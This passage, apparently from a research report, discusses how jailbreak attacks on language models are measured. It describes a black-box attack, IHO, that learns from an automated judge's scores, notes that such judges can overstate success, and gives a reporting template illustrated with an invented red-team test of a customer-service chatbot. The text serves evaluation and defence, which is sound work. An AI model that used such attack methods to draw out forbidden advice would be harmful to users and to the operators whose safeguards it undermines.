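The other proposal is a standard attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) introduce in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. They want an equivalent for language models of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that made tests of image classifiers more reliable. IHO needs only the target's text replies and works without redesign against models with added filters. The researchers gave nearly all the attacks they tested the same budget of 512 replies from the target per request.

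IHO did best against most of the models the researchers tested, and considerably outperformed earlier attacks on GLM-5.3-flash, a hosted model with an undisclosed detector. The researchers also found that automated judges could overstate success rates by up to 213%, to more than three times the true rate. IHO kept its lead when people judged the replies. That check was important because IHO learns from an automated judge's scores, and could have learned to fool the judge instead of eliciting harmful replies.

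Attacks with the same budget per request can still differ in how much training they had beforehand. IHO trains on 60 requests before Limbach and colleagues test it on 40 new ones, and in some tests it has already trained against the same target. A standard attack would make defences easier to compare, but testers would still have to report this training. They would also need other attacks, because developers could train their models to resist the standard one.

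### A reporting template

The template below covers both the attacker's access and the other causes of a gap. The invented example describes a test of a customer-service chatbot against an account holder who can read replies and try again.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The decision the test should inform | How often can a persistent customer get forbidden advice? |
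| Target | Model, version, interface, date, system prompt, sampling settings and defences | The public web app on 3–7 November 2026, with its usual hidden system prompt, default settings and message filter |
| Requests | Number, source and method of selection | 100 requests about fraud, written before the test and not filtered by difficulty |
| Feedback | Everything each query returns | Generated text and a notice when the filter blocks a message |
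| Budget | Queries, attempts, conversation length and bans | Up to 200 single-message queries per request, stopping at the first success; test accounts exempt from bans |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model and its defences | Knows that a filter exists, but not which one |
| Preparation | Other models, data and earlier practice on the target | One open model drafts messages; no practice on this product |
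| Judge | Definition of success, the judge's inputs and human checks | The reply must give usable help; an automated judge sees the original request and the reply; two people check every flagged reply and 200 others |
| Controls | Plain requests and rival attacks with the same access | Plain requests succeed on 3 of 100 when sent once and 9 of 100 when sent up to 200 times |
| Main result | Counts, uncertainty and results at several budgets | 5 successes within 1 query, 14 within 10, 25 within 50 and 34 within 200; 95% interval for the last figure, 25% to 44% |
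| Reliability | How often successful inputs work again | Each of the 34 inputs sent in five new conversations; 102 of 170 replies harmful (60%) |
| Effort | Total queries, time, hardware and cost, including failures | 14,560 queries, or about 428 per success; 31 hours on one rented graphics processor; $190 |
| Records | What other researchers can inspect | Scores for every query and request; harmful text available to approved researchers |
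| Limits | What the test leaves out | Long conversations, account bans and attackers who know the filter's design |

In the example, an attacker who can keep trying succeeds on 34% of requests. An attacker who practises first and then needs the input to work in one new conversation succeeds on about 20%, because only 60% of the successful inputs work again when repeated. The plain-request control shows that persistence alone accounts for up to 9 of the 34 successes. Without that row, a reader might credit all 34 to the attack method.
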